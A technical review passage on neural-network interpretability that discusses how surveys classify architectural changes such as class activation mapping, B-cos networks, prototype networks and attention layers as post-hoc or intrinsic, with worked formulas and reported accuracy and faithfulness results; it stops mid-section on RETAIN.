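# Explaining neural networks by changing their architecture: between post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability

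## Post-hoc and intrinsic explanation, and the methods that fit neither

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns neural networks, which compute a prediction from too many numbers for anyone to follow the calculation. Researchers usually sort the field's methods into two classes. A post-hoc explanation comes from a procedure outside the model, run after training. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its own structure, or a designed part of it, supplies the explanation.

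Methods that change a neural network to make it easier to explain don't fit well in either class. A developer might add a layer that weighs the parts of the input, force the prediction through named concepts such as "wing colour", or attach rules. Surveys have placed these methods in both classes. The label matters because readers may infer from "post-hoc" that the model is unchanged and performs as before, and from "intrinsic" that the explanation is true to what the model computes. For an altered network, neither conclusion follows from the label alone.

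### How a network turns an input into a prediction

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each unit in the layer computes one of the resulting numbers, called its activation for that input, and the layer's activations are the input to the next layer. The first layer's input is the brightness of the pixels in an image, or numbers that stand for the words in a text.

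The last layer produces a score for each possible output, called a logit. If the activations that reach it are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the logit for class *k* is a weighted sum:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj} h_j$$

A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%.

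This last step is easy to interpret by itself, because each activation adds *w*·*h* to the logit and we can list these amounts. But it is unclear what the activations represent. In image networks, early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and deeper layers to parts of objects. However, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that a single unit often responds to a mixture of patterns. Many of the architectural changes in this field keep the simple sum at the end and try to make its terms meaningful.

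Training sets the network's weights by repeating the same steps many times. The network makes predictions for examples with known answers, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't push units to represent things a person would recognise.

A network can be viewed as a backbone that turns the raw input into internal numbers, followed by a final classifier that works on them. A developer can put an explanatory component between the two before training, so that all the weights adjust to it, or retrofit the component, which means adding it to a network that is already trained. The network is called the original model before this change and the modified model after it.

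### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, invented a case in which the two differ. A system classifies texts and colours the words that supposedly determined its decision. In fact, it colours random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with this system will do better than people without the colouring, because an odd-looking explanation warns them of a mistake. The explanation is useful and usually convincing, but it is unfaithful by design because the coloured words had nothing to do with the decision.

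User ratings and users' success at a task therefore cannot establish faithfulness, which has to be tested on the model itself. An erasure test, for instance, removes the words that the explanation marks as important and measures how much the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always differ from the model on some inputs. The practical question is how far a given method can be relied on, and for which models and inputs.

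### The two classes as Lipton and Rudin framed them

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated two questions that people had grouped under the word "interpretability". Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else users can learn from it, for example through a heat map over an image or a list of similar past cases.

Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it arrives at a unique solution. By these standards, a model's type is a poor guide to its transparency, since a linear model with thousands of inputs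 or a very deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a small neural network. Post-hoc explanation has the advantage of leaving predictive performance unchanged, but Lipton warned that someone may tune it, deliberately or not, until it gives misleading but plausible accounts. Lipton called the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation useful for organising the field but added that it "is not absolute".

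Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use models that are interpretable from the start. Her central argument is that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model in every respect, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

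A post-hoc model may also match the original model's predictions but use different features to make them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a fitted model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

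In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) granted that the criticism of post-hoc explanations is valid, but gave the usual reply that interpretable designs tend to be specific to one task, are difficult to build, and are rarely built in industry. An organisation can apply a post-hoc method to whatever model it already has, and the method can help when a court asks, after some harm, why a system acted as it did. Rudin conceded that interpretable models take more computation and domain knowledge, and that many organisations lack staff who can build them, but argued that in high-stakes work the extra labour costs less than a flawed model.

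The two sides are partly talking about different data. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. Raw images and text have no such columns, so useful features must first be computed, nearly always by a neural network.

One of the best-known arguments for building interpretability in, Rudin's, relies for images on adding a component to a standard network. Rudin's collaborators appended a "prototype layer" to an ordinary image network. The layer compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and the network adds up the similarities to classify the picture. Because the network actually uses these similarities, Rudin counts it as interpretable and its explanations as "not posthoc". It was about as accurate as the original networks.

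Jacovi and Goldberg also cautioned that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their example was attention, a mechanism that takes a weighted average over input positions. Researchers had treated the attention weights as a built-in explanation until several experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### How altered networks came to count as post-hoc

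The most explicit case of misfiling is in a large and influential survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), which sorted some 400 publications into transparent models and post-hoc techniques. It describes post-hoc techniques as communicating how "an already developed model" produces its predictions, but the same chapter also covers a good deal of work that alters the developed model.

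The chapter's methods for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, include class activation mapping, which inserts an extra pooling layer before the final classifier to draw heat maps. Another method adds a penalty during training that pushes each filter to respond to one specific part of an object. The chapter divides the methods for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, into two groups. One studies what the network has learned without changing its architecture. The other works "by modifying RNN architectures", and its leading example is RETAIN, a network with two levels of attention used mainly on medical records. A further subsection collects hybrids, including networks constrained by a base of logical statements and networks paired with a more readable "twin" that retrieves similar past cases. The twin method can leave the original network unchanged,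 so this subsection contains both ordinary post-hoc explanation and altered networks.

The most likely reason for this is how the paper separates the two classes. It adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency and assumes that a model meeting none of them needs a separate method to explain it. A deep network with an attention layer fails all three because nobody can simulate it, most of its parts have no intuitive meaning, and nobody can prove much about its training. It is therefore classed as post-hoc by default, even though the explanation comes from the network itself. The scheme has no class for a network with one readable component, which is neither transparent as a whole nor explained from outside.

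Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seem to have partly noticed the problem. Elsewhere in the survey, they write that interpretability comes from the design of the model, which would put RETAIN in the other class. They also report an older three-way scheme, with one category for models "specifically designed to simplify the interpretation of their own behavior", and remark that a method can belong to different branches depending on how one looks at it.

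### Where other surveys put the same methods

Within two years, *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) divided the methods differently, into three families: visualisation, distillation (training a simple model to imitate the network) and intrinsic methods. It defines intrinsic methods as networks designed to give an explanation along with the output, which can be trained for both at once. RETAIN fits that definition well, but the paper lists class activation mapping under visualisation, presumably because it produces a heat map like the other methods there.

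Madsen and colleagues call a method post-hoc if it can be applied after training, and intrinsic if the architecture helps to provide the explanation. Their examples of intrinsic methods include attention and prototype networks. They note that people often call intrinsic models "white boxes", though usually only part of the model is transparent, and this reservation applies to most altered networks. They mention networks that answer a question by first writing out a small program, such as "find, filter, take the largest number". A person can read the program, but how the network arrived at it may still be obscure.

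Surveys from 2025 and 2026 agree on some of this. Ji and colleagues count designs based on attention, concepts, prototypes and rules as self-interpretable, their word for intrinsic, and reserve "post-hoc" for separate explainers applied to a trained model. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) also class prototype networks and concept bottlenecks (layers whose units stand for named human concepts and through which the prediction must pass) as self-interpretable. They include networks whose filters are shaped by a special training penalty, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had classed as post-hoc. But they define post-hoc work as studying a trained model "without altering it" and give class activation mapping as an example, even though it adds a layer to the model.

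Attention remains the most disputed case. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) class attention weights as intrinsic because the model computes them while producing its output. For what they call organisational convenience, however, their review discusses attention alongside gradient-based heat maps, which they class as post-hoc. *T-MoXAI* (2026), a paper on explaining models of medical and other time-based data, also treats attention as intrinsic and cites RETAIN. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) classes displaying attention weights as a post-hoc method. The last two papers both say that post-hoc methods leave the model unmodified.

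Part of that contradiction disappears once the model is specified. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers because they need them to work, and displaying the attention weights of a trained transformer does not change the model. RETAIN has attention because its designers wanted something to show to doctors. A classification by technique puts both cases under "attention". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds a third class, mechanistic interpretability, for work that tests causal claims about a network's internal parts. It notes that a picture of attention weights can be mere observation or one step in such a test.

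### Three questions to ask of any method

Since the labels shift from survey to survey, it is safer to ask about the facts they are supposed to summarise.

How a modified model relates to the original depends on when the component was added and whether the backbone was then retrained. If the component was there from the start of training, the backbone has adapted to it, and there may never have been an original model to compare with. If it was added later and the backbone was kept frozen, the backbone's activations are the same as in the original model, and only the computation after them has changed. If the whole network was retrained after the addition, an original exists, but the modified model may have diverged from it.

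Methods differ in whether the prediction passes through the interpretable component. In Rudin's prototype network it does, because the class scores are sums of the displayed similarities. A module that reads the activations and writes a justification next to the output could be deleted without changing any prediction. In mixed cases, a side channel carries information to the output around the interpretable part. This distinction doesn't depend on when the component was added, since a late component can carry the entire prediction and one that was present from the start can be bypassed.

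When a method changes a network's architecture to explain it, the explained model may not be the one in use. If a hospital runs an ordinary network, for example, a research team might add an attention layer to a copy, retrain it and show its attention weights to the doctors. Those weights describe the copy, which may use different calculations from the hospital's network even if the two agree on nearly every patient. Rudin raised this objection to the COMPAS analysis. The hospital can remove the problem by switching to the modified model, but it then has to measure accuracy again, because an explanation method is only guaranteed to preserve performance if it leaves the model unchanged.

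## Altered image classifiers: pooling layers, aligned weights and prototypes

Developers often explain an image classifier's decision with a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture that raised the predicted class's score. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping, which computes this map from the same values the network uses to calculate the score. The method only works if the network's last layers have a particular form, so many networks have to be altered first.

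### Class activation mapping

Each filter in a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. In older networks such as AlexNet and VGGnet, the last feature maps feed into several fully connected layers, where every unit combines the numbers from all positions. The numbers that come out of these layers therefore no longer correspond to particular places in the image.

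Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers and put in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. A single final layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Let *A*ᵏ be the *k*-th feature map, *Z* the number of positions in it, and *w* the weight that connects it to class *c*. Then the score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

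The two expressions differ only in the order of the sums. In the second, the bracket contains one number for each position. These numbers form the class activation map, and their average is the class score.

For example, suppose that there are two 2×2 feature maps, with class weights 2 and −1:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both average 1, so the class score is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1. If we apply the weights before averaging, we get the map

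$$2A^1 - A^2=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's average is 4/4 = 1, the same as the score, so the map accounts for the whole score. The top-left position raised the score and the two bottom positions lowered it. A program enlarges the map to the size of the image for display.

The new final layer has no weights at first, so the network needs further training. Zhou and colleagues also removed some convolutional layers to get a finer grid (14×14 for VGGnet and GoogLeNet), added a new convolutional layer, and fine-tuned each network on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The share of validation images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Two extra convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. The paper describes the typical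 loss as 1–2%, which is about right if the true class only has to be among the top five predictions, but too low for the top prediction alone.

In return, networks trained only on class labels could locate objects. Boxes drawn around the highlighted regions gave the best network a localisation error of 37.1% on the test set, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on human-drawn boxes.

Class activation mapping requires altering some networks, such as VGGnet, but not others. GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, so Zhou and colleagues could compute maps for the original version. They changed it anyway because its 7×7 grid gave less accurate bounding boxes.

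The map divides the score exactly among positions in the last feature maps, but each activation there depends on a region of the image that is usually much larger than one grid cell. The enlarged map therefore doesn't show exactly how much each part of the image contributed to the score.

### Grad-CAM, and the same map without the alteration

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to draw similar maps without changing the network. Their method uses gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if an activation changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions of a feature map and uses the result as the map's weight:

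$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{heat map}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If the network has the pooling layer, differentiating the formula for *S* gives a gradient of *w*/*Z* at every position and for every image, so the average gradient is also *w*/*Z*. Grad-CAM therefore uses the same weights as class activation mapping, divided by a constant that disappears when a program scales the colours for display.

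In the example above, the gradients are 2/4 = 0.5 for the first feature map and −1/4 = −0.25 for the second. The weighted sum is the earlier map divided by four, with 2 at the top left and −0.5 in both bottom positions. Grad-CAM then sets the negative values to zero, so the heat map shows the evidence for the class but not the evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative positions probably belong to other objects. When they kept the negative values, the localisation error rose from about 60% to 75%.

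With fully connected layers, the gradients differ across positions, so averaging them loses information. Suppose the later layers add the activation at the top left of a feature map to the score and subtract the one at the bottom right. The gradients are +1 and −1, so their average is zero and the feature map is missing from the heat map, however much it contributed to the score. Grad-CAM accounts for the score exactly when the network has the pooling layer (before it drops the negative values), but only approximately without it.

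Grad-CAM has the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the original VGG-16 misclassified 30.4% of images and the version altered for class activation mapping misclassified 33.4%, while the boxes the two methods placed around objects were about equally accurate. Grad-CAM also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about images. It helped researchers find a bias in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. The heat maps initially highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers balanced the training images and retrained the network, the maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes.

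The same picture can come from an explanation built into the network or from an outside procedure, and a viewer can't tell which. The network's last layers determine whether the picture accounts for the whole score.

### B-cos networks

Wan and colleagues note that most research on explaining image recognition deals with the final features and the classifier, and that work on the backbone is still at an early stage. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced B-cos networks in *B-cos Networks* as an attempt to explain the entire calculation, from the pixels to the class score.

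They build on a property of the many ordinary networks that use only weighted sums and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a fixed input **x**, this function either passes a number on or blocks it, so the whole network amounts to one linear calculation, **W**(**x**)**x** + **b**(**x**), whose weights differ from input to input. These weights don't fully explain the output, because the term **b**(**x**), which comes from constants called biases in the layers, doesn't belong to any pixel. The weights also tend to look like noise.

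Böhle and colleagues removed the biases and changed what each unit computes. An ordinary unit's weighted sum equals the length of **w** times the length of **x** times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written **ŵ**, and raises the cosine to a power *B*:

$$\text{B-cos}(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{w})=\|\mathbf{x}\|\,|\cos(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{w}})|^{B}\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\cos(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{w}})\big)=\big(|\cos(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{w}})|^{B-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}\big)^{T}\mathbf{x}$$

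Here sgn is the sign of the cosine. The right-hand side is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but its weights shrink when the input points in a different direction from **ŵ**. For example, if *B* = 2, **ŵ** = (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5, the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the unit uses the weights (0.6, 0) and outputs 1.8. For the input (3, 0), the cosine is 1 and the output is 3.

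Since every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and a product of matrices is itself a matrix, the whole network collapses to one linear map per input:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{W}_L(\mathbf{a}_L)\cdots\mathbf{W}_2(\mathbf{a}_2)\,\mathbf{W}_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}$$

where **a**₂ to **a**_L are the inputs of the later layers. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight in **W**(**x**) gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. The power *B* is meant to make these weights readable. A unit can only reach its maximum output if its weights point in the same direction as its input, so training for high scores on the correct class pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. When Böhle and colleagues displayed the weights as colours, they resembled the objects.

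Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, a pixel with zero contribution may still have influenced it. In the small example, the second input number always has a contribution of zero, yet changing it from 0 to 4 lowered the output from 3 to 1.8. This can happen because the weights, though correct for the given input, depend on all of it. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, argues that the decomposition is more than a formal identity because high activations require alignment. That is a good reason to take large contributions seriously, but it doesn't tell us which pixels lowered a score by making the input less aligned with the weights.

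The B-cos networks lost little accuracy. Trained from scratch on ImageNet, the B-cos versions of four standard networks scored between 1.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the originals, and with longer training the B-cos DenseNet-121 matched its original. The modified networks took up to 60% longer to train and run. A higher *B* made the explanations clearer, but on a smaller image benchmark accuracy fell from 93.8% at *B* = 1.25 to 92.4% at *B* = 2.5.

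To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues put nine images of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution for each class fell in the correct cell. The B-cos contributions scored nearly perfectly, and every post-hoc method they tried on the same networks did worse.

Later work extended the design to other architectures, including vision transformers in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). According to *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which applies the design to image generators, the transformer work dropped the strict ban on biases. The explanations still looked good in experiments, but they were no longer guaranteed to account for the whole output.

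### Converting networks that are already trained

Training a large network from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so a design that requires it is of little use to someone who already has a good model. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted trained networks instead. They first rewrote an ordinary network as a B-cos network with *B* = 1 and biases, without changing its outputs. They then set *B* to 2, deleted the biases, and trained the network further to recover its accuracy.

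For ResNet-18, a small image network, the conversion raised the average share of contributions in the correct grid cell from 21% to 88%. With a higher *B* but the biases kept, the share was only 47%. In this case, removing the biases improved the explanations and barely changed accuracy.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for seven of the twelve networks that Arya and colleagues converted.

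| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-Ti (transformer) | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| ViTc-L (transformer) | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

Converted networks were usually more accurate than networks trained from scratch. On average, they were 2.5 points more accurate and reached the same accuracy about five times faster. Five of the twelve converted networks were also more accurate than the originals, although this may be partly because they had up to 90 more passes through the training data. The ResNet-50 with newer weights, the most accurate original, lost 3.6 points. This is only one case, but it suggests that conversion may reduce accuracy most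 in networks that are already very well trained.

Arya and colleagues also converted the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by training the converted version to reproduce the original's internal vectors. The converted version came fairly close to the original's accuracy on a range of tasks. However, its heat maps explain the converted version, and the original CLIP may compute matching vectors in a different way.

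In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the conversion to language models. They started from BERT and two related models, which learn from large amounts of text and are then fine-tuned for a particular task. They removed the biases and the final activation functions, set *B* to 1.5, and used fine-tuning both to adapt the models to these changes and to teach them the task. Accuracy fell by at most about one point on news topics and hate speech, but by 4.2 points on film reviews. Extra B-cos training on general text before fine-tuning recovered nearly half of that loss.

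Wang and colleagues then ran an erasure test by masking words. The table gives the average drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points. A larger drop suggests a more faithful explanation.

| Task | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | Built-in explanation, B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
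| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The built-in explanations scored best on every task, and the paper reports an average lead of 14.6 points over the best post-hoc methods on the ordinary model. But that comparison changes both the model and the explanation method. For film reviews, applying a post-hoc method to the converted model closed most of the gap, perhaps because masking words affects the two models differently. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, with a lead of 5 to 6 points for news and film reviews and about 15 for hate speech.

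The conversion also changed the models' behaviour. Among test examples containing the word "black", 49% had the label for hate speech. Ordinary BERT assigned that label to 53% of these examples, the converted model with *B* = 1.5 to 57%, and one with *B* = 2.5 to 74%. Wang and colleagues point out that better explanations make such bias easier to find, but a developer who converted a model only to understand it would have made it more biased. The experiments covered only models that classify text, so they don't show whether the method would work for models that generate it.

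*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classes both B-cos networks and B-cos language models as intrinsic. This is reasonable for the finished models, since the linear map is the calculation itself. But the converted models began as ordinary trained networks, so the label can't require that a model was designed to be interpretable from the start.

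### Prototype networks

Another way to explain a classification is to point to similar examples. Someone identifying a bird might say that its head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's. ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Rudin cites as an interpretable design for images, works similarly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) described it in *This Looks Like That*.

Its backbone is an ordinary convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet, with two small layers added. It turns a picture of 224×224 pixels into a 7×7 grid, with a vector of several hundred numbers (128 to 512) in each cell. The next layer stores prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, ten for each class. For each prototype **p**, the network measures the squared distance to the vector **z** in every cell and turns it into a similarity, of which it keeps the highest:

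$$g_{\mathbf{p}}=\max_{\mathbf{z}}\ \log\frac{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2+1}{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored head and 4.4 to a stored wing of that species. Both similarities contributed to the correct classification.

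Training has three stages:

1. The backbone and the prototypes learn together. Besides accuracy, the training rewards images for having a cell close to a prototype of their own class, and for having no cells close to prototypes of other classes.
2. The program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of the same class. From then on, every prototype belongs to an actual picture that users can look at.
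3. The final weights are adjusted while everything else stays fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

On cropped photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the same network without prototypes for two of the six backbones (by up to 2.9 percentage points) and less accurate for the other four (by up to 3.5). Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best networks of the time, but users would have three times as many prototypes to check.

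*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, divides the case for calling them inherently interpretable into three claims: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. The third has to be tested, and users have to judge it from pictures that play no role in the classification.

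### Why the highlighted patch can be wrong

The network compares vectors, but users need to see patches of an image. As *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7×7 grid of similarities to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and shows the region with the top 5% of values. ProtoTree, a related design that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, sets every cell except the one with the highest similarity to zero before enlarging the grid. Removing this visualisation step would not change any prediction, so this part of the explanation is post-hoc, even though the similarity scores are not.

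A grid of 49 cells can't show fine detail, because each cell covers 32×32 pixels when we lay the grid over the photograph. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that any gradual shading in the overlay is probably an artefact of enlarging the grid.

The more serious problem is that the vector in a cell also depends on pixels outside the area beneath it. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers a cell can contain information from far across the image. Enlarging the grid assumes that a cell in the top-left corner describes the top-left corner of the image, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that this assumption is easy to invalidate.

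Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype match depends only on the highlighted part of the image. They found the most similar prototype for each bird photograph and drew a box around the top 10% of the enlarged map. They then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would reduce the similarity. The similarity often dropped and the box moved, which showed that the match also depended on pixels outside the box. In one example, the similarity fell by 75%. ProtoPNet did worse than the three related designs in the test on all but one of the measures.

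The test shows that a match can depend on what is outside the box, contrary to the natural reading of the display. It doesn't measure how much ordinary backgrounds affect the matches, because the search was for the most damaging changes.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that the enlarged similarity maps were less faithful than methods that trace a similarity score back through the backbone to individual pixels. Some maps highlighted only the background, even though the same scores traced back mostly to the bird. Someone checking the network for bias would have concluded from these maps that it recognised birds by their surroundings. The effect was smaller for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree because ProtoPNet used cropped photographs in which the bird fills most of the frame.

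### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change how the patches are displayed without changing the network. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) argues that enlargement ignores the model and covers far more than the relevant pixels. It describes prototypical relevance propagation, which passes the similarity score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step. This gives finer and more faithful patches. But people use the same kind of post-hoc method on ordinary networks, and prototype networks were supposed to make such methods unnecessary.

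The alternative is to train the network to make the simple display more accurate. Sacha and colleagues passed each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. All four designs became more robust to changes outside the box, and ProtoPNet improved the most. The second pass increased training time by about 40%. A backbone whose cells depend on smaller regions of the image also helped, which supports the explanation that cells drawing on distant pixels cause the problem.

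Even when the highlighted pixels are correct, users may not know why the network treats two patches as similar. Two bird heads could match in colour, shape or feather pattern, but the network gives only a single similarity score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds another method, applied after training, to explain the prototypes.

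## Attention layers added to a network

In a text classifier with an attention layer, the vector for a word can depend on other words in the text, just as the vector in a prototype network's grid cell can depend on pixels far outside the patch that users see. Much of the long dispute about whether attention weights explain a prediction stems from this dependence.

### How an attention layer works

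A recurrent network processes a text word by word and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each word. Many classifiers run one such network forwards and another backwards and join their states at every position. The simplest way to classify the text is to use only the last state, but then all the relevant information from a long text has to fit into one vector. Attention, which researchers first used in machine translation, replaces the last state with a weighted average of all the states.

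If **h**ₜ is the state at position *t*, the layer computes

$$e_t=\mathbf{v}^{T}\tanh(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_s \exp(e_s)},\qquad \mathbf{c}=\sum_t \alpha_t\mathbf{h}_t$$

The first formula gives each position a score, using numbers **v**, **W** and **b** that the network learns in training. (The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.) The second is the softmax, which is also used to turn logits into probabilities. Here it turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The third formula averages the states using these weights, and the final classifier takes this average as its input. A program can then colour each word according to its weight.

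For a single logit, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the last step in a useful way. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the classifier can be moved inside the sum:

$$z=\mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t\mathbf{h}_t+b=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t+b)=\sum_t\alpha_t\,p_t$$

Here *p*ₜ is the logit that the network would produce if position *t* had all the weight. Suppose a text has three positions with *p* = 1, 1 and −1. The weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give a logit of 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give the same logit. A user would see the first word highlighted in one case and the second word in the other. Moving the large weight to the third position would change the logit to −0.6, so the weights affect the output here, but only when they shift between positions that differ in *p*. If every *p* were 1, no choice of weights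 could change the output.

The weights also apply to hidden states, each of which can carry information about several words. In "the film was not good", the state at "good" probably reflects "not" as well, and the state at the full stop may reflect the whole sentence. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) accept that attention shows how much each state counts in the average, but not that it measures how important each word is, because the recurrent network can mix or move information between positions before it reaches the attention layer.

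### RETAIN: attention without mixed states

RETAIN avoids this mixing by reversing the usual order. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed it for medical records, in which a patient is a sequence of visits and each visit is a set of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. RETAIN's recurrent networks only compute attention weights. The information that these weights multiply reaches the output without passing through a recurrent network. The calculation has five steps:

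1. A matrix turns the codes of visit *j* into a vector **v**ⱼ, which is simply the sum of one learned vector **u**ₖ for each code *k* in the visit.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest and produces one weight αⱼ per visit, through a softmax.
3. Another recurrent network produces a vector **β**ⱼ for each visit, with a number between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of **v**ⱼ.
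4. The network multiplies **v**ⱼ by **β**ⱼ coordinate by coordinate (written ⊙), multiplies the result by αⱼ, and adds up the visits.
5. A final classifier with weights **w** turns the sum into a logit.

Each code's contribution to the logit can therefore be read off:

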